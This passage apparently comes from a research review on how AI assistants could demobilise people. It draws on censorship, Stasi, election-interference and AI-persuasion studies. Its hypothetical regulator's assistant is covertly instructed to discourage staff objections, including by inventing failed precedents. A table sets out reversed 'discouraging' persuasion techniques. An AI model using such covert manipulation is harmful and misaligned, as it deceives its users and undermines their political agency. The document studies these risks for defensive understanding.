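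In a later experiment, the same three researchers wrote their own posts and submitted them to 100 Chinese websites. Again, censors were more likely to remove posts about events with collective-action potential, whether the posts supported or opposed the government. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019) challenges the conclusion that the government tolerates criticism in general. Gueorguiev and Malesky point out in it that the government sometimes asks the public to comment on its policies, so some of the criticism that censors left up may have been invited.

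This distinction shows how someone could make the regulator's assistant less useful for resistance while still letting it discuss the licence. An analyst's request for arguments against the licence has little collective-action potential, much less than her request for help finding colleagues who also want to object. Chinese chatbots refuse some political requests, but a less obvious system could help her fully with the arguments and give only vague answers about finding colleagues.

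### What officials post instead

China's government also adds posts of its own. In 2017, King, Pan and Roberts published a study of emails leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. The emails contained more than 43,000 posts that people had written for the government while posing as ordinary citizens. Nearly all of these people worked for government agencies.

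In the leaked posts, the writers almost never argued with critics, though many observers had assumed they did. About 80% of the posts praised China, its history or its achievements, and many appeared in coordinated bursts around events that might lead to protest. One burst followed deadly riots in the Xinjiang region in June 2013. King, Pan and Roberts conclude that the aim was to change the subject. They extrapolate from the one district to about 448 million such posts a year across China, a figure much less certain than the number in the leak.

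The two studies show convincingly that Chinese officials try to prevent collective action, but not that people protested less as a result. The government might continue an ineffective programme because local officials want to look busy, and a burst of cheerful posts might end around the time people would have lost interest anyway.

Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu analysed 13.2 billion posts that censors had missed on the social media service Weibo, written between 2009 and 2013. They found that Weibo helped protests and strikes spread from one city to another. This is indirect evidence that removing more posts would probably have reduced protest, but it also means that the censors let through enough information for people to learn from events elsewhere.

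### The Stasi's campaigns against individuals

While China's censors mostly target messages, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, also tried to discourage particular people. In the 1970s the government wanted foreign recognition and had reason to avoid conspicuous political trials, so the Stasi increasingly used a method it called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. A 1976 directive told officers to damage opponents' reputations, arrange failures in their careers and personal lives, undermine their confidence, and create distrust within their groups.

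Officers might spread a rumour that a dissident was an informer, send anonymous letters to his wife, or repeatedly block his promotion. For example, they planned to break up the marriage of the activists Gerd and Ulrike Poppe. The victim often couldn't tell whether anybody was behind his bad luck. This is the clearest historical case of deliberate pacification, since the aim was to make opponents too isolated, busy or exhausted to act.

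The directive and the files are strong evidence of intent and method, but much weaker evidence of success, because officers reported on their own work and had a reason to claim good results. Many victims suffered lasting harm, but officers didn't choose their targets at random, and dissidents who gave up their activism might have done so anyway. Others carried on, including both Poppes, who were still active in the opposition in 1989.

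By 1989 the Stasi had about 189,000 unofficial informers in a population of about 16 million. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied surveillance as a whole more systematically, by comparing counties on either side of the borders between East German districts. Each district had its own Stasi office, and some offices recruited far more informers than others, so neighbouring counties that were otherwise similar could have very different numbers of informers.

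After reunification, people in the counties with more informers trusted each other and public institutions less, were less likely to vote, and had lower incomes and higher unemployment. This suggests that the harm can outlast the organisation that caused it. But the comparison includes every effect of having more informers, including fear and economic damage, so it can't isolate the effect of decomposition. The border method also works only if the districts' administrations didn't differ in other important ways.

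Open repression could make people more politically active. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, compared places in East Germany using data from 1984 to 1989. They used records of local surveillance operations to account for existing dissent. Protest in 1989 was more likely where the state had imprisoned more people for political reasons. They argue that imprisonment made it easier for the opposition to organise.

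If Lohmann is right about the Leipzig marches, the Stasi also targeted the wrong people, because it mostly harassed known dissidents. It had no practical way to run a personal campaign against each of the hundreds of thousands of ordinary citizens who eventually marched.

### Telling Black Americans not to vote

The Russian Internet Research Agency tried to discourage people from voting on a larger scale before the 2016 US presidential election. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the agency targeted Black Americans more than any other group. The agency's staff ran accounts that appeared to belong to Black activists, gained followers with posts about racism and Black culture, and later urged those followers to stay home or vote for a minor candidate. In October 2016, the staff wrote on one Instagram account, "Woke Blacks", that Black people would be "better off without voting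 AT ALL".

Black turnout then fell from 66.6% in 2012 to 59.6% in 2016, according to US census surveys. The drop is poor evidence that the messages worked, because Barack Obama, the first Black president, was no longer on the ballot. Black turnout had also been about 60% in 2004, before he first ran.

The best study of individual voters is by Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023), and it is the basis for Schroeder and colleagues' concession that the Russian posts on Twitter had no detectable effect. Eady's team surveyed about 1,500 Americans several times during the 2016 campaign, identified which posts from Russian accounts had appeared in their feeds, and compared this with changes in their attitudes and voting. In the last month of the campaign, respondents could see about 4 such posts a day on average, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from US politicians.

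The finding makes a large effect on typical Twitter users unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the campaign against Black voters, because strong Republicans saw most of the Russian posts in the study, and the agency's posts drew more reactions on Instagram and Facebook than on Twitter. A survey of 1,500 people could also miss a small effect or one limited to a small group. Young Mie Kim and colleagues have since reported that people who saw Facebook adverts discouraging them from voting in 2016 were slightly less likely to vote. But advertisers chose whom to target, so the people who saw the adverts may have differed from others in ways that are hard to adjust for.

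A 2010 Facebook experiment gives a rough idea of how much one online message can change turnout. Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. Robert Bond and colleagues found that this raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with showing no message. A discouraging message might lower turnout by the same amount. Donald Trump won Michigan in 2016 by 10,704 votes. To reduce Hillary Clinton's vote there by that many, such a message would have had to reach about 2.7 million of her potential voters, which is more than the number who voted for her in the state.

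Repeated messages from a trusted account might work better than a single one. Still, the calculation suggests that weak discouragement is a poor way to change the result of a large election unless the race is extremely close. But discouraging one person can be enough to change the result of a vote by five officials.

### The five conditions and the price of discouragement

The historical cases support some of the five conditions for a realistic case of pacification much better than others.

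| Condition | Historical evidence | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches the target | Good for the public, since most East Germans watched Western television; poor for Russia's Twitter campaign, which most users hardly saw | People may ask an assistant about the very decision that somebody wants them to accept |
| It lowers motivation | Moderate: television made young East Germans more content, but the Stasi's own reports are unreliable | Replies could address one person's particular doubts |
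| Costly action falls | Mixed: fewer people applied to leave where they had Western television, but protest was no rarer there | Discouraging many more people becomes affordable, though each attempt may still be weak |
| The effect lasts | Good for low trust after Stasi surveillance; unknown for a single message | Daily use could renew a short-lived effect |
| It escapes notice | Moderate: hidden friction provokes less resistance than open censorship, but leaks and archives exposed several programmes | Fewer people need to know about the plan |

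The third condition is the least well supported. The best evidence that people became more content comes from East Germany, whose government fell soon afterwards, and the best evidence of deliberate discouragement comes from programmes whose effects are uncertain. But someone who needs people to stay quiet only until a licence is approved has an easier task than the East German government had.

AI would make the biggest difference by reducing the labour needed to influence people one at a time. The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees as well as its informers, and a campaign against one dissident could occupy several of them for months. An AI system could read a person's messages, guess what discourages her and write suitable replies in seconds. It would be less useful for tasks that require physical presence or authority, such as searching her flat or blocking her promotion.

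Lower costs would also make it practical to target people less accurately. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 employees, 20 of whom would start a protest. A program that scans their messages identifies 18 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, or 499 people. Only about one in 29 of the people it flags would start a protest. A secret police force couldn't run personal campaigns against all 517, but an AI assistant could give each of them slightly more discouraging answers at almost no extra expense.

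Each additional target also makes exposure more likely. If 517 people get unusually gloomy advice, some may compare it with what their colleagues got. But fewer people would know about the plan. The Zhanggong office needed hundreds of people to write its posts, and researchers learned of the posts because somebody leaked the office's emails. Only one or two people might know about a discouraging instruction in an assistant's configuration, although anyone who obtained a copy could read its exact wording.

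## Experiments in which AI tries to change political action

In most of the historical cases, nobody can say what people would have done if the government had left them alone. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to talk to an AI system that tries to influence them and others to talk to one about something unrelated, then comparing the two groups.

Most political experiments with AI measure only opinions, but a few recent ones also measured whether people signed petitions or donated money. These come closer to testing whether AI could make people passive, although the AI was trying to make people act.

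### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant trials, which collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK. Four of the five researchers are affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

The researchers gave each participant one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the welfare of mother pigs. Participants rated how much they supported it and then chatted with a leading AI model for about seven minutes. The model had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. About a fifth of the participants instead chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics. Everyone could then sign the petition, which meant entering a name and email address and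 agreeing to updates from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted people as signing only if they completed every step.

In the first study, in September 2025, persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. In the second, in March 2026, the rise was 19.7 points. The second study used some newer models, but it also used different instructions and some different petitions, so the larger rise doesn't show that newer models are better at getting people to sign.

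In the first study, participants could also give the organisation part of a bonus that ranged from 50 pence to £4, and click on a screen up to 100 times to raise extra money for it. People who had talked to the persuasive AI gave about 8 pence more and made only 2.3 more clicks on average. The difference in clicks is no longer statistically significant if the petition on child poverty is excluded. Clicking is tedious rather than risky, but the result suggests that AI may change easy actions more than ones that take effort. A formal objection takes far more effort than signing or clicking.

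### Eight ways to get a signature

For the second study, the researchers wrote eight sets of instructions. Seven used one technique each, and the eighth let the model choose among the techniques and combine them. The table lists the seven techniques, each with a guess at how someone might reverse it to discourage action. The researchers tested only the versions that encourage action.

| Technique | What the model did | A discouraging version |
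|---|---|---|
| Planning | Settled when, where and how the person would act | Suggest that she decide later |
| Growing commitment | Moved from shared values to a stated intention to a pledge | Get her to agree that she is busy, then that this can wait |
| Emotion | Used vivid stories to arouse empathy and outrage | Describe the problem in a flat, soothing way |
| Identity | Described her as someone who acts on her values | Praise her for being a reasonable colleague |
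| Regret | Asked how she would feel if she did nothing | Ask how she would feel after weeks of wasted work |
| Facts about the issue | Explained why the cause was important and urgent | Give facts that make it look minor |
| Facts about impact | Showed what individual actions had achieved | List earlier attempts that failed |

All eight sets of instructions increased signing. Facts about the issue increased it least, by 16.2 points, and letting the model choose the technique increased it most, by 23.7. Planning increased it by 21.2 points, and growing commitment increased it by 20.6. Because the choice of technique made so little difference, Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to talk to the AI is the harder task.

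The regulator's assistant used a discouraging version of the impact technique when it told the analyst that the last nine objections had changed nothing.

### Action without much change of opinion

The researchers also checked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also changed signing most. A correlation of 1 would mean the two effects rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight sets of instructions in the second, neither of which is distinguishable from zero.

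These correlations are uncertain because they compare only 15 and 8 versions of the AI, respectively. By a standard approximation, the first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.47 to 0.55, and the second with one from −0.60 to 0.79. Neither correlation compares individual people, so the people who signed could still be the ones whose opinions changed.

Other results from the same trials are more convincing. Every technique greatly increased signing of the petition, including some that had no significant effect on how much people supported it. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get signatures. Versions of the AI that people said taught them more also changed their opinions more (with a correlation of 0.87 in the first study), but they didn't produce more signatures.

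The two effects also occurred largely in different people. Opinions shifted mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the AI increased signing mainly by mobilising those who already had.

Demobilisation depends on the same gap between opinion and action. If a seven-minute conversation can lead a passive supporter to act with little change in her views, a different conversation might lead an active supporter to stop. But every persuasive model in these trials encouraged people to act, so the trials can't show whether discouragement would work as well.

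### Whether it works in reverse

Nobody appears to have published a trial designed to test whether AI can discourage people from voting, protesting or signing petitions. Such a trial could be fairly harmless. Researchers could have an AI model try to talk people out of signing a petition, explain the experiment to them afterwards, and offer them the petition again.

There are reasons to expect discouragement to have a weaker effect than encouragement. Many people who agree with a petition never sign it because nobody has asked them, and a friendly request is enough to change that. People who would sign without being asked are probably more determined, and so harder to dissuade. Also, if only 10% of people would have signed, discouragement can lower the signing rate by at most 10 percentage points.

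But it is easier to get people to put off acting than to get them to act. People in the petition trials had to complete several steps on a website, whereas an AI assistant could make an analyst miss a deadline just by getting her to delay her objection.

The nearest published evidence comes from three election experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025). AI models argued for a candidate before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants reported which candidate they preferred and how likely they were to vote.

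In the United States, Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Trump model rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher afterwards on a 100-point scale. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Harris model rated theirs 2.4 points higher. When people talked to a model that favoured the other candidate, their stated likelihood of voting didn't change significantly, and given the margins of error, an average fall of more than about three-quarters of a point is unlikely.

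That is mildly reassuring, because at least half of these voters had said beforehand that they were 100% likely to vote, so their answers had plenty of room to fall. But a presidential election gives people unusually strong reasons to take part, and according to Nature Asia, the models were instructed to be positive, respectful and fact-based. The effect might be larger with a gloomier model or a decision that voters care less about.

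Other experiments had mixed results on turnout, and a small fall can easily mislead. Canadians who backed Mark Carney and had put their likelihood of voting at 100% rated it 1.2 points lower after talking to a pro-Carney model. The model probably didn't put them off voting, since it argued for the candidate they already supported. People who start at the top of a scale can only stay there or move down, and a few will give a slightly lower answer the second time they are asked.

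In the published peer review of *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee pointed out that the researchers had not measured real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. People overstate how likely they are to vote, and a conversation may change what they say more than what they do.

### Bots and the ties between activists

AI might also weaken a movement without discouraging anyone directly. In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026), Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres studied Twitter accounts at the centre of the Black Lives Matter protests after the police killing of George Floyd. They looked at who retweeted whom during the peak on 7 and 8 June 2020 and again in early September.

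For each of 3,291 human users, the study measured how many of the user's human contacts were connected to one another. These connections declined more for users whose contacts had interacted with more bots during the peak. The same was true of close-knit communities, and the losses were concentrated among supporters of the movement. Li and colleagues argue that bots may harm activism more by loosening the ties between activists than by changing beliefs.

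If that is right, it could raise the thresholds at which people join in, since someone who has lost touch with other activists has fewer friends to follow. But nobody assigned the bots at random, so users whose contacts attract many bots may differ from others, and people brought together by a popular hashtag may drift apart anyway. The bot-detection software also classified 55% of the accounts at the centre of the protests as automated, so it may have mistaken some very active people for bots. A loss of retweets also doesn't show that anyone stopped protesting. The bots mostly spread messages and weren't chatbots that talked to activists one at a time.

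### Persuading people that acting is pointless

Experiments on persuasion are also somewhat relevant to pacification, since AI might convince people that political action is pointless. But these experiments measure people's views on candidates and policies, not whether they think acting is worthwhile.

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) summarises the main results of the election experiments. A pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The models were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

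*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) examined what makes AI persuasive, using nearly 77,000 responses in the UK on more than 700 political issues. The experiments varied which model people talked to, how developers had trained it, its strategy, and whether it knew personal details about them. According to Waldron, the best ways to make a model more persuasive were to tell it to use as many facts as possible and to train it specifically to persuade. The most persuasive model moved people who disagreed with it by 25 points. More persuasive models were also less accurate, perhaps because they ran out of accurate facts to use.

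Tailoring a message to the individual seems to matter less than many people fear. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But in Poland, Lin and colleagues found that a model arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski raised his supporters' stated likelihood of voting more when it tailored its arguments to them. They don't report the same pattern among his opponent's supporters.

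AI can also be more persuasive than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers. The AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

The AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Those whose partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied. An assistant that invented a history of failed objections might therefore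 be believed, unless staff could check that history against the agency's records.

The same researchers tested whether AI could change what people did with real money. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI explained what individual donations achieve, and people who talked to it gave 21.3 pence more on average than a control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by only 6.6 pence. As with the petitions, the AI encouraged an easy action that few people would object to.

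### How long the effects last

The evidence on opinions suggests that one conversation has a substantial effect for about a month and a small one after that. In the US election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months after the comparison with experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

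Whether AI's effects on action last is less certain. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate, and the AI's effect was no longer detectable. The petition trials measured signing only once, immediately after the conversation.

One discouraging conversation might therefore affect a decision due next week, but probably not one due next year. None of these experiments tested an assistant that repeats the message every day.

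### The price of a conversation

In these trials, researchers paid people to talk to AI. Outside a trial, someone who wants to influence people first has to get their attention, and the Russian posts of 2016 show how hard that can be.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what this would cost. They first ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total and found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video. They then calculated

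$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost of reaching one person}}{\text{chance of changing that person's view}}$$

The researchers bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 per conversation including the cost of running the model. They assumed that each conversation had a 5% chance of changing someone's view, as in their survey a month after treatment, so each persuaded voter would cost $74. Paying people to take part reduced this to between $48 and $53. They estimated that a video advert would cost about $100 per persuaded voter.

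But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in the real world as in the survey, while the video would have only 1% of its survey effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the experts they had asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the video's cost to about $7 per voter.

It is reasonable to expect the chatbot's effect to survive somewhat better than the video's, since a person who replies to a chatbot is paying attention and a person waiting for a video advert to end may not be. But at these prices, the unpaid chatbot is cheaper only if its effect survives at least 74 times as well. The estimate of $48 to $74 therefore doesn't show that chatbots are a cheap way to influence the public.

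Reaching many people is also difficult. Of 8,253 people who saw a Meta advert offering payment, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages in a conversation. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing such an advert to 130 million Americans would change about 57,000 votes.

### A million sympathisers and twelve analysts

The petition trials give a rough idea of what reach does to the total effect. Suppose a campaign has a million sympathisers who haven't signed its petition, and 1% of them agree to talk to its chatbot. If the chatbot is as effective as the AI in the second petition study, the result is

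$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.197 = 1{,}970$$

more signatures. That might be useful to the campaign, but it is only about 0.2% of the sympathisers. The real figure could well be lower, because the people in the trials were paid to pay attention.

Someone who wanted to discourage signing would have an even harder time. If 10% of the million, or 100,000 people, would otherwise have signed, only about 1,000 of them would be among the 10,000 who talked to a chatbot. Even if the chatbot dissuaded all of them, the petition would lose only 1% of its signatures.

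The twelve analysts, by contrast, already use the assistant, so nobody has to buy adverts or pay them to talk to it. Suppose the assistant has a 19.7% chance of putting off for good each of the six who are willing to object. If the others didn't care what their colleagues did, the average number of objections would fall from six to about 4.8. With their thresholds of 0 to 5, it falls to about three.

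The 19.7% in this calculation comes from trials in which AI encouraged people to sign something, and the figure for discouraging a formal objection could be much lower. But the comparison with the petition doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the same weak influence matters far more in a small office where everyone uses the assistant than in a large public that mostly ignores it.

### What people think of AI that contacts them

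People may also resent political messages from AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. Either a human or an AI chatbot would contact them, with the aim of either informing them or changing their mind.

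In both countries, people rated contact by AI as less acceptable than contact by a human, by just over half a point on a seven-point scale. They also saw it as a greater threat to their freedom, trusted the organisation behind it less, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. But they were no less willing to have the conversation.

This suggests that dislike of AI won't do much to protect people from a persuasive chatbot, since they are as willing to talk to it as to a human. Wanting to avoid future campaigns is also a small step towards withdrawing from politics. A hostile group might even send AI messages in a movement's name to put off its supporters, though nobody tested this. However, the participants were reacting to a description of a campaign they disagreed with, and real contact from their own side might bother them less.

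Telling people they are talking to AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Chen and colleagues had a chatbot pose as a human to some participants and identify itself as AI to others, and it was equally persuasive to both groups. Doubts about its motives may matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it was less successful when people perceived it as politically biased.

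*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings more directly. Some participants read a general warning before a conversation with an AI model meant to change their views, and in one study others also learned the model's goal. The general warning gave some protection. An agency could easily show its staff such a warning, but it could tell them their assistant's goal only if it knew about the instruction to discourage objections.

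## Experiments on emotion, effort and reliance on AI

An assistant could also make people less likely to act without arguing about politics. It might calm someone angry enough to object, or get them so used to quick answers that weeks of paperwork seem unbearable. Psychologists have studied both effects, along with people's tendency to accept whatever answer an AI gives. But they have mostly used puzzles, quizzes and private quarrels, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to politics.

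### Why people act together

Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 results from earlier research in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008). People were more willing to take part in collective action if they felt their group suffered an injustice (a correlation of 0.35), if they believed that acting together would work (0.34), and if they identified with the group (0.38). Feelings about injustice, such as anger, were more strongly linked to this willingness than the judgement alone that something was unfair. The three psychologists propose that identifying with the group also has an indirect effect, by making people feel an injustice more strongly and believe more in their group's ability to act.

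Someone who wanted people to be passive could try to weaken any of these motives. An assistant could soothe the analyst's anger about the licence, tell her that objections fail, or treat her complaint as a private worry unrelated to her colleagues. The regulator's assistant used only the second method, making objections look futile.

Many of the studies measured willingness to act rather than action, and most of the results are correlations. Anger may lead people to protest, but protesting can also make people angrier and bring them closer to other protesters. Changing a motive might therefore change behaviour less than the correlations suggest.

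### Feeling better and doing less

Political anger is unpleasant, and people try to get rid of it. In *The Political Is Personal* (2023), Brett Ford, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues had 198 Americans keep a diary about politics for two weeks and another 811 keep one for three weeks. Political events often upset people but also made them more motivated to volunteer or protest. Many people distracted themselves or tried to think about the event in a less upsetting way, which psychologists call reappraisal. Both strategies were associated with better wellbeing but less motivation to act. The researchers then told people which strategy to use in experiments, and the results supported the same trade-off.

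A chatbot can easily offer distraction and reappraisal. If the analyst writes late at night that she is furious about the licence, a kind reply might point out that one decision rarely settles the future of a technology and suggest that she get some sleep. This could be good advice and still make her less likely to object. But participants in these studies managed their emotions without a chatbot, and the main outcome was motivation rather than protest attendance. Comfort might also keep people in a movement longer, since activists who never calm down may burn out, but a three-week diary is too short to show that.

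Research on friendly contact between unequal groups raises a similar concern. Members of a disadvantaged group who get on well with members of an advantaged one can become less inclined to challenge the inequality, which psychologists call a "sedative" effect. In *The Irony of Harmony* (2009), Tamar Saguy and colleagues put students into two groups and let one of them divide extra course credits between the two. Beforehand, the groups talked about either what they had in common or how they differed. When they had talked about what they had in common, the group without control of the credits paid less attention to the inequality and expected a fair share. The group in control kept more of the credits for itself after both kinds of conversation.

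The effect is small outside the laboratory. A 2023 meta-analysis by Nils Reimer and Nikhil Sengupta of 98 studies of disadvantaged groups found a correlation of only about −0.06 between contact with advantaged groups and collective action. In a sizeable minority of the studies, people with more contact supported change more. The effect also seems to depend on what the advantaged person says. In *Friend or Ally* (2013), Julia Becker and colleagues found that contact did not reduce interest in collective action when the advantaged person openly called the inequality illegitimate.

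An AI assistant isn't a member of an advantaged group, so this is only an analogy. It suggests that an assistant's pleasantness alone won't make people passive, and that much depends on whether the assistant acknowledges that their complaint is reasonable.

### Moderate opinions and passive people

One experiment comes close to testing whether AI can calm people politically. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), from the German economic research institute ZEW, tested a chatbot that tried to move people towards the middle of a political dispute. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated how much the next US administration should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). People who chose the midpoint, keeping support at its current level, could not take part. The rest had up to six minutes with a chatbot that either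 argued for the midpoint or discussed the topic without trying to change their minds.

About 33% of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot moved towards the middle, compared with 9% of the comparison group. Most people in both groups didn't move. Walter puts the reduction in polarisation at about 20 percentage points. On the seven-point scale, the persuasive chatbot group's average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 points more than the comparison group's. The effect was still statistically significant about a month later, when 70% of the participants answered a survey that the researcher had disguised as an unrelated study.

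A second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with human persuaders and with a page of text containing the same arguments. All three reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant difference between them. People enjoyed the chatbot most, but enjoyment didn't predict whether they changed their minds once the analysis controlled for what they had learned and how much they trusted the source.

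The Ukraine experiment measured participation, but only weakly. At the end, people could copy a ready-made message for their representative in Congress and click a link to find the representative's contact details. Very few did either, and nobody knows whether those who copied the message sent it. The differences between the groups were not significant.

The experiment was too small to show that the chatbot left participation unchanged. Suppose that 3% of the roughly 400 people in each group would normally use the link. If the chatbot halved that rate, about 12 people would use the link in one group and 6 in the other, a difference that could easily happen by chance. To detect that drop reliably, the experiment would have needed about 1,500 people in each group.

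People can become more moderate without becoming passive. Someone who moves from wanting to end all support for Ukraine to wanting to keep it at its current level can campaign just as hard for her new view. More people chose the moderate message to Congress after talking to the persuasive chatbot, although the numbers were too small to mean much.

Becoming more moderate could still make some people less active. The political scientist Diana Mutz found in 2002 that Americans whose friends disagreed with them about politics were less likely to take part in it, partly because they felt torn. People who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were also slightly less certain of their opinions than the comparison group. But the comparison chatbot was told to make people feel validated and more confident, so it may have caused some of that difference.

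### Taking the answer as given

An assistant that tells an analyst objections never work can discourage her only if she believes it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They tested for it with reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic problem of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

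In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven problems. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time.

People without the chatbot solved 46% of the problems. People with it solved 71% when it was set to answer correctly and 32% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They were also more confident, at 77% on average compared with 65%. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so people with access to it solved about 51% overall, slightly more than those without it. Relying on it was therefore reasonable on average, but it left people vulnerable to whoever controlled the answers.

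The pattern appeared again in a second experiment with 485 people, some of whom had only 30 seconds per problem. It was weaker but still present in a third experiment with 450 people, in which the researchers paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they were right. But about a third of the participants in the second experiment used the chatbot once or never, and they were about as accurate as people working alone.

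*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on a related question, with 3,132 people. These experiments measured whether people would decline to answer, which the earlier ones hadn't, so they were not a replication. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that the AI system nearly always got wrong.

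| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| Prewritten AI advice on request | 44% | 3% |
| Participants also rate their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| The same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| No confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| The same, with reminders of money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| AI advice appears automatically | 35% | 1% |
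| The same, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

When money was at stake, people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering made sense only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. With AI advice they almost always answered, although far fewer of their answers were correct. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence without money at stake rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. But the participants didn't know that the questions were chosen so that the AI would get them wrong, and it is not unreasonable to trust a system that is usually right about other things.

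An analyst who doesn't know whether an objection would work might file one to find out. If the assistant confidently estimates that it would fail, she may consider the question settled. But she might believe an optimistic estimate just as readily, so these experiments show that whoever writes the answer has influence, but not that this influence makes people passive.

The money made people more careful. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment, people who were reminded of it before every question asked for AI advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. An official deciding whether to risk her career has a stronger reason to check the AI's advice than someone who might lose 10 cents. But a forecast about her own objection is hard to check in advance, unlike a fact about a film, which she could look up.

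Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, attribute part of the problem to chatbots that give a single finished answer in one confident voice. They propose showing several personas side by side. For example, one could tell the analyst why nine objections had failed, while another suggested how to write a better one. Their paper is a literature review, so it doesn't show that this would work.

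### Giving up sooner

Relying on AI could also leave people less willing to make an effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In each, some participants solved a series of problems with an AI assistant that could give them the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and since wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

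In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final fraction problems, compared with 11% in the control group. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. People who were bad at fractions could reach three by using AI, so more of them may have remained in the AI group than in the control group.

The second experiment, the largest with 585 people in the analysis, fixed this by testing participants before the AI became available. The AI group solved fewer of the final problems (71% compared with 77% for the control group). It also skipped more of them (10% compared with 7%), but that difference was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, 168 people remained in the analysis, and the AI group skipped 8% of the problems compared with 1%. In an average of the second and third experiments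 that gives more weight to the larger, the AI group's skip rate was about 4 percentage points higher.

How people used the assistant may have affected how many problems they skipped. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked it for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task to begin with.

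Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. If so, an assistant could discourage objections just by refusing to draft them. Once the analysts were used to having it write every memo in seconds, writing a formal objection without its help might feel much slower than it did five years ago, even though it would take no longer.

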